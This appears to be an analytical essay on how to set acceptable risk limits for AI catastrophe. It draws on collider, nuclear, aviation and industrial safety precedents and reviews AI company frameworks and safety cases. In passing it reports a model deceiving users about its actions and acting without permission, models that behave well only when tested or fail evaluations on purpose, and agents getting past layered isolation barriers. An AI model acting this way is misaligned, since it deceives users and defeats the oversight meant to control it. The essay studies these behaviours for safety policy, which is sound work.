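A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is flawed.

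| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist mentioned the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure in a talk about black holes. With these chances of error, it is no more reassuring than one in a billion. A calculated probability can be taken at face value only if a disaster would be extremely unlikely even if the safety argument were flawed. Dropping a pencil meets this condition, since a mistake in a proof that pencils are safe wouldn't make them dangerous. For colliders, nobody has a good way to estimate how likely a disaster would be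 if the argument were flawed.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The CERN panel's argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Physicists have also made such mistakes when a great deal depended on the result. Los Alamos expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield at most 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. The laboratory's model had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

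The collider arguments had flaws as well. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is biased evidence. Observers can only live on planets that have survived, so they would see a long and safe history even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom offered a new bound based on how late the Earth formed, reasoning that if catastrophes were frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours. Kent argues in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction is also flawed. Most of these catastrophes can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, he says, so a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it forms.

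Independent arguments can reduce the danger of such errors. Theory predicts that any tiny black holes the LHC made would evaporate at once. If that theory is wrong, they probably can't lose their electric charge either, because the process that would remove it relies on similar physics. The Earth would then have stopped the charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If black holes do lose their charge, the survival of the dense stars is still evidence that they are harmless. If each of three independent arguments had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Real arguments share some assumptions, so the true chance is higher.

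Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if the safety case had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. CERN started the collider anyway. It has done no harm since, but this is only weak evidence that Ord and colleagues were too cautious, because a machine with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe would almost certainly have done no harm either.

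They also applied the formula to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and that the report should be believed, the risk in the first row of the table is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Limits for ordinary hazards

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risks from the ones people already live with. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in those imposed on them for a similar benefit. He also counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used this as a standard for nuclear ones. His method assumes that people approve of the risks they live with, but they may not know about those risks or have any choice. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) notes that surveys are another way to find out which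 risks people accept. Jones's model of AI doesn't distinguish between chosen and imposed risks. Dividing his 4.9% cutoff by 1,000 would give about 0.005%, though nobody knows whether Starr's ratio holds for risks this large.

British regulators combine fixed limits with a duty to keep lowering the risk. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks at sites with major accident hazards into three bands. Operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of the cost. They may accept a tolerable risk only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). If a risk is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date good practice can be enough.

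The usual boundaries are based on one person's chance of dying in a given year. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable for members of the public who have it imposed on them for the good of society. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These numbers come from HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which HSE inspectors still use. Industry also uses the numbers widely, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to how it uses them in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

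"Reasonably practicable" means that an operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a measure costs $500,000 and would prevent 0.02 deaths on average over the life of a plant. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $200,000, so the measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. A regulator who considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeded three times the benefit would still require it. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, this judgement should also reflect the possibility that many people die at once.

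Nuclear regulators compare reactors with other dangers. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. Worldwide, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima, five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. Regulators can check their calculations against this record, but it isn't a fair test of the American benchmark because many of those years came from older or very different designs.

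Aviation regulators based their limit for system failures on the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore set a limit of one catastrophic failure in 10 million flight hours for all of a new aircraft's systems combined. They assumed there were about 100 ways for such a failure to happen, so they limited each to one in a billion hours. AI developers could divide a total risk limit among their releases in the same way.

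### Extending a curve to eight billion deaths

For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators also use societal-risk curves, which show how often accidents of at least a given size may happen, with lower limits for larger accidents. In Britain, an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is usually considered intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. At that limit, an accident that kills 50 people causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Keeping the same average for an accident that kills eight billion people gives a limit of about 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, or 1 in 800 billion.

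Other starting points and slopes give very different results. Kent began with a British rule for radioactive waste, which he read as forbidding anything with more than a 1 in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Some steeper curves require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer. Physicists at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid.

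| Starting point | Rule for larger accidents | Yearly limit for eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test | None needed | 1 in a billion |
| 50 deaths, 1 in 5,000 a year | Same average deaths | 1 in 800 billion |
| 5 deaths, 1 in a million a year (Kent) | Same average deaths | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 50 deaths, 1 in 5,000 a year | Ten times the deaths, a hundred times rarer | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

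Regulators meant these curves for single sites, and nobody has tested whether people want them extended to accidents 160 million times larger. A technology that served the whole world might replace thousands of plants, each with its own risk allowance. If it replaced 10,000, the limit would rise from 1 in 800 billion to 1 in 80 million. But on Parfit's view of extinction, the limit should be stricter than one that holds average deaths constant.

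The world already fails most of these tests. The asteroid risk alone is at least 800 times the limit of 1 in 800 billion, so a technology that removed that risk could exceed the limit itself and still make humanity safer. Kent objects to the asteroid test because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't excuse itself by saying that far more die naturally. Both points are right, because the technology would replace a larger risk with a smaller one, while the industry would add to the deaths that already occur.

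Compliance with a limit of 1 in 800 billion would also be impossible to demonstrate. If the safety argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk if it were flawed would have to be below about 1 in 800 million. Anyone who proposes such a limit for AI is in effect proposing a ban and should defend the proposal as a ban.

The British limit for individuals, 1 in 10,000 a year, already applies to extinction, because if everyone would die, each person's risk is the same as humanity's. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year, or 100 times that limit. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group's estimate of 20% by 2100 averages about 0.3% a year, which is 30 times the limit if the catastrophe kills everyone. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% averages about 1 in 60,000 a year, which is within the limit, though developers would still have to make the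 risk as low as reasonably practicable. If the whole 0.12% fell in a single year, it would be 12 times the limit.

### What carries over to AI

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so regulators can count failures. AI takeover has no such record, which was one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to the forecasts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this difference is only one of degree. Engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, and NASA still had to decide. Even so, the available numbers for AI are not as reliable as those for aircraft.

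Bethe could dismiss atmospheric ignition because physicists understood the forces between nuclei well, and the collider physicists could point to cosmic rays. AI researchers have no comparable theory and no naturally occurring superintelligences to observe. The formula for flawed arguments therefore matters most when a developer claims that a system is very safe. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-million risk from its tests, but there is a 1% chance that the tests were misleading, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000. The formula would barely change an estimate that was already 10%.

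AI's possible benefits are a reason to allow more risk from it than from a collider, which mainly offers knowledge. But the British limit for the public already covers risks imposed for the benefit of society as a whole, and the limit for workers, who are paid and have some choice, is only ten times higher. A much higher limit for AI would need evidence that the people exposed will receive the benefits and couldn't get them more safely.

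Ordinary safety rules also rely on being able to recover from failures. Boeing underestimated the danger of a fault in the flight-control software of its 737 MAX, partly because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft, and American airlines couldn't fly it for 20 months while Boeing fixed the fault. AI companies and governments can similarly fix problems after break-ins and other limited failures, but not after extinction.

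Other lessons from the colliders are about procedure. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone planned a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the result. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team should assess the safety of an experiment while another tries to show that it is dangerous, and that each should criticise the other's work in turn. Both would be easier for an AI company to follow before it has spent billions of dollars on a system than when the system is ready to launch.

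## Limits proposed and used for AI

For reactors and chemical plants, regulators limit the chance of an accident or a death. AI companies mostly name abilities, such as hacking well-defended computers, that a system may not have unless the company adds stronger safeguards.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A risk threshold is a limit stated in terms of the probability and size of a harm. For example, a company might decide not to release a system that would raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. A capability threshold is a limit stated in terms of what a system can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two and recommends using both.

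Risk thresholds deal directly with harm, which is what people care about. They also use the same unit for different dangers, so a company can notice if it is spending heavily to prevent one death from cyberattacks while ignoring ten from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once an expensive system is ready, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

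The risk is hard to estimate. A tester can find out fairly quickly whether a model can break into a certain kind of server. The chance that criminals use it to shut down a hospital also depends on how many criminals want to, how good the hospital's defences are and whether the developer's safeguards work. Companies can exploit this uncertainty, since a company that has to keep the risk below 0.01% has a reason to estimate it at 0.009%. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different people to judge each step of an attack. Splitting the work could make the total estimate too low, though, if the people judging the later steps forget to assume that the earlier ones have succeeded.

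Capability thresholds avoid much of this uncertainty. But a company that sets them without considering how likely harm is may allow far more risk from one ability than from another. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could cause great harm, and not how likely it was to. They advise companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a system. They add that regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk society should accept.

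### From ten deaths a year to a test result

An invented example shows how a company could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose a regulator tolerates an average of 10 extra deaths a year from biological attacks that a company's AI makes possible. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, the AI must not raise the yearly chance of one by more than 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that 20 groups a year try to build a weapon for such an attack, and that each has a 10-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The AI must then not raise each group's chance above 15 in a million.

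The company now needs a threshold it can test. Suppose the hardest step is growing the organism, and 2% of untrained volunteers can do this with a harmless substitute and an internet connection. If the AI helps only with this step, the model reaches the threshold when 3% of volunteers succeed with its help. If safeguards keep nine out of ten groups from getting any help, the threshold rises to 12%, because the success rate of the remaining groups can rise by 10 percentage points instead of 1 before the total risk becomes too high.

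The threshold depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If 200 groups were trying instead of 20, the AI could acceptably raise each group's chance of success by only 5%, and the threshold without safeguards would fall from 3% to 2.1%. An experiment would need more than 7,000 volunteers to reliably distinguish a 3% success rate from 2%, and more than 600,000 to distinguish 2.1% from 2%. These difficulties help explain why companies describe their thresholds in words, and why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

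The calculation for loss of control would also have to include the probability that the system tries to escape or take power, which no trial with volunteers can measure.

A limit also has to specify whether it covers each company separately or all of them together. If five companies may each cause 10 deaths a year, together they may cause 50. The limit also has to specify whether it applies to the total risk or only to the risk each company adds.

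### Russell's limit and Tegmark's calculation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the risk of extinction from AI to about 1 in 100 million a year. The operator of a nuclear plant has to show by analysis that a meltdown is extremely unlikely, and Russell thinks AI developers should have to do the same for losing control of their systems. He wants a much lower limit than the one for meltdowns because extinction would be far worse.

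With eight billion people alive, Russell's limit of a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction per year amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. It is 10,000 times stricter than the American benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. But if a typical meltdown killed 1,000 people, a limit that allowed the same expected deaths per year as one reactor would be about 1 in 80 billion. Russell's figure is therefore a judgement, and someone could use the same comparison to defend a much stricter one.

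The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has asked AI companies to calculate their risk rather than meet a particular limit. In May 2025 he told the Guardian that they should work out the probability of losing control of superintelligence before they build it, and that saying they feel good about it isn't enough. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Compton's figure for the Trinity test. He hoped that if several companies published their results, governments would find it easier to agree on common safety rules.

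His own estimate of about 90% drew on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a paper he wrote with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker supervisor and a stronger AI. They considered an AI with a 400-point Elo advantage, which in chess would mean scoring about 91% against the weaker player. The supervisor's chance of success was 52% in the most favourable of four games and between 9% and 14% in the others. The paper shows that such a calculation is possible, but it does not show that results from games between today's models apply to superintelligence.

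### Limits and estimates on one scale

The table converts earlier figures into ten-year risks and compares each with Russell's limit. It spreads forecasts for 2100 evenly over the years until then. Any one-time gamble is assumed to take place within the decade. So is the outcome Amodei had in mind, because he gave no period.

| Figure | Limit or estimate | Risk over ten years | Multiple of Russell's limit | Orders of magnitude above it |
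|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Limit | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0 |
| Compton, Trinity test | Limit | 3 in a million | 30 | 1.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Estimate | 0.05% | 4,900 | 3.7 |
| British limit for the public | Limit | 0.1% | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Growiec and Prettner | Limit | 0.28% | 28,000 | 4.4 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Estimate | 0.39% | 39,000 | 4.6 |
| Aaronson | Limit | 2% | 200,000 | 5.3 |
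| Jones, faster growth only | Limit | 4.9% | 490,000 | 5.7 |
| Hinton and Hubinger | Estimate | 10% | 1 million | 6.0 |
| Bostrom, when waiting is possible | Limit | 19% | 1.9 million | 6.3 |
| Amodei | Estimate | 25% | 2.5 million | 6.4 |
| Jones, growth and longer lives | Limit | 29% | 2.9 million | 6.5 |

On these figures, people disagree more about how much risk to accept than about how large the risk is. The highest limit in the table is 2.9 million times the lowest, while the highest estimate is about 500 times the lowest. Even the more extreme estimates outside the table, LeCun's under 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99%, differ by a factor of about 10,000. Every estimate in the table is thousands of times higher than Russell's limit and below Jones's limit of 29%.

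Some of this spread arises because the proposals address different questions. Jones and Bostrom calculate what a gamble is worth to the people taking it, including its benefits. Russell asks, as a regulator would, how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on others. But regulators' limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits in several industries, in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

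Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. The same is true of aircraft, and it is the reason for having a limit. Developers can use a limit to work out how much safer a system has to become. If nobody could change the risk, a limit could only allow or forbid the technology.

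### What the EU Code and the companies require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and may add estimates of probability. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must explain why the remaining risk meets that standard, leave a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is too high.

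OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to meet the Code and a Californian law. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It has no separate limit for extinction, which would kill 160 million times as many people as the 50-death minimum. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for most of these risks, and it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It doesn't define those levels with a probability, and makes the decision through a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

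OpenAI's limits are least developed for loss of control. Its framework has three tiers for this risk, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improving AI. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. In the top tier, people monitoring the model can't reliably tell whether it is escaping their control. A company could easily miss such a model unless the model demonstrated its ability when asked, because the ability that puts it in the tier would also help it hide.

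OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a system with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a High system and while it is still developing a Critical one. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

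Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since February, the policy has required a pause only when the company has a significant lead. *Risk Report* (2026), from August, breaks its argument about misalignment into eight claims, with likelihoods given in words. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment, unnoticed by Anthropic, that affects its behaviour everywhere. Another is that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

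These words are too vague to show whether the risk is below a given cutoff, because readers could turn them into very different numbers. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 75%, the chance that such misalignment exists and Anthropic's defences fail is 0.25%, just below Growiec and Prettner's cutoff of 0.28%. If the words mean 5% and 55%, the chance is about 2.3%, roughly eight times the cutoff. Neither result is an estimate of the chance of extinction, since the model might lack the ability to do much damage, which is another of Anthropic's claims, and catastrophic harm can fall far short of extinction.

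Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability levels. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when tests suggest a model is close to one of these levels, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response. Like the other two companies' documents, the framework lists dangerous abilities and safeguards but does not state a maximum acceptable probability of existential catastrophe.

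A company has little to gain by publishing a numerical risk limit. A limit of 1% would cause outrage, since half of the Australians in Noetel's survey wouldn't accept even that much risk, and no company could show that its most advanced systems met a limit of one in a million. But without a number, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its own rule.

Companies can also move their thresholds. Anthropic changed two between its latest reports, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to rewrite its rules after its unreleased Astra model had come close to the Critical level for hacking. A revision can make a threshold stricter or correct a mistake. But a limit that a company can change when its newest model gets close to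 it protects much less against wishful thinking than one that somebody else controls.

### Three decisions in September 2026

On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, its first model to reach that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

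The release didn't break OpenAI's rules, which allow the release of a Critical model with strong enough safeguards. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, so the classification made the release safer and more expensive. Whether the release was justified depends on how often the safeguards fail and how much harm results when they do, which the threshold doesn't measure.

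Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the new model deceived users more about what it had done and carried out tasks without asking permission. Neither problem is a dangerous new capability, so a developer that checked only capability thresholds could have released a model that was no more capable than its predecessor but less likely to follow instructions.

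Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 but raised the rating to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September. The change is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's honesty, since a company that only wanted to sound safe would have kept the better rating. It is less reassuring about the risk, because "low" could mean twice as much risk as "very low" or a hundred times as much, and nobody outside the company knows how much higher the rating would have to go before Anthropic decided not to release a model.

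### Safety cases

In other dangerous industries, a company often has to argue that its system is safe enough before using it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk.

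A test result can be evidence in a safety case, but the developer also has to explain why it supports the conclusion. For example, if a company argues that its model can't escape, it has to show that the barriers work, that the testers tried hard enough to get past them, and that the model didn't deliberately fail. Critics can then challenge a particular step in the argument.

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The documents would cover how training encourages good behaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it watches for misconduct. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those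 in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial press, describes how OpenAI intends to review the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. This resembles Ord and colleagues' suggestion that one team should try to show that an experiment is dangerous. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run stops automatically.

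Individual vetoes make reckless decisions less likely because one cautious reviewer can prevent them. But the reviewers all work for a company that loses money when training stops. thezvi wants the board to have a veto too, and OpenAI to count attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list of precautions covers the dangers its authors thought of, and a much more intelligent system might find others.

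The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public use of the finished model. By 18 November OpenAI had gone somewhat further. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before public use.

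Outsiders will be able to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Their scrutiny should make it harder for OpenAI to choose flattering estimates, though the evaluators depend on the company for access.

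### Why testing can't show that a risk is tiny

Suppose a model passes all 300 independent safety tests it is given. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing them all, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

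Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Even that may not be enough for a widely used system. If people gave it a billion tasks a day, a rate just under one in a million would still allow almost 1,000 failures a day. Showing that a yearly risk is below Russell's limit would take the equivalent of 300 million years of safe operation.

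The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them will pass three million as easily as 300. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models get larger. OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in a test as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to bring them out.

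Aircraft engineers meet limits of one failure in a billion hours without flying a prototype for the three billion hours needed to show this directly. They test the parts separately and show that several would have to fail at once. OpenAI uses a related idea. It puts several layers of protection around its models, such as monitoring and isolation from the internet, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. If three layers each let through fewer than 1% of attempts, and they fail independently, fewer than one attempt in a million gets past all three. About 900 successful tests, 300 for each layer, would be enough to support the 1% figures.

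But a misaligned AI, unlike an engine, might look for a way to make its safeguards fail together. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model understands its safeguards well enough to defeat all three layers, the total risk is at least about 1 in 1,000, however well each layer performs in tests. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that several safeguards can fail at once, since the agents got past both the barriers separating them from each other and the barriers around the whole group.

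### What limits can do without reliable probabilities

A limit can be useful even if nobody can measure the risk precisely. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, a decision that didn't require knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Developers can use comparisons like this to choose which of two systems to release, or to check whether a change in training has helped. But the comparisons don't show that the better system is safe, and a series of models that each behave slightly better than the last could still become more dangerous as their abilities grow.

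A limit also settles who has to prove what. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of a serious failure, and a model has passed 300 tests. That result is compatible with any risk from zero to almost 1%. On this evidence, the company can go ahead if a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, but if the company has to show that the model is safe, it must wait until the model has passed about 3,000 tests or it has found another convincing argument.

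OpenAI has sometimes accepted this burden of proof. It says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Russell wants to apply the same principle to extinction. No developer could meet his limit with present methods, so adopting it now would amount to a ban on superintelligence until the science improves. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden on the people who want restrictions. This disagreement matters most when the evidence is weakest, because the side that has to prove its case will then usually lose.

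The most recent proposals would extend capability thresholds to the whole industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that society would decide how far superintelligence may go. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

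OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity is easy to calculate but hard to compare between companies. It also misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach the limit. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing. OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.
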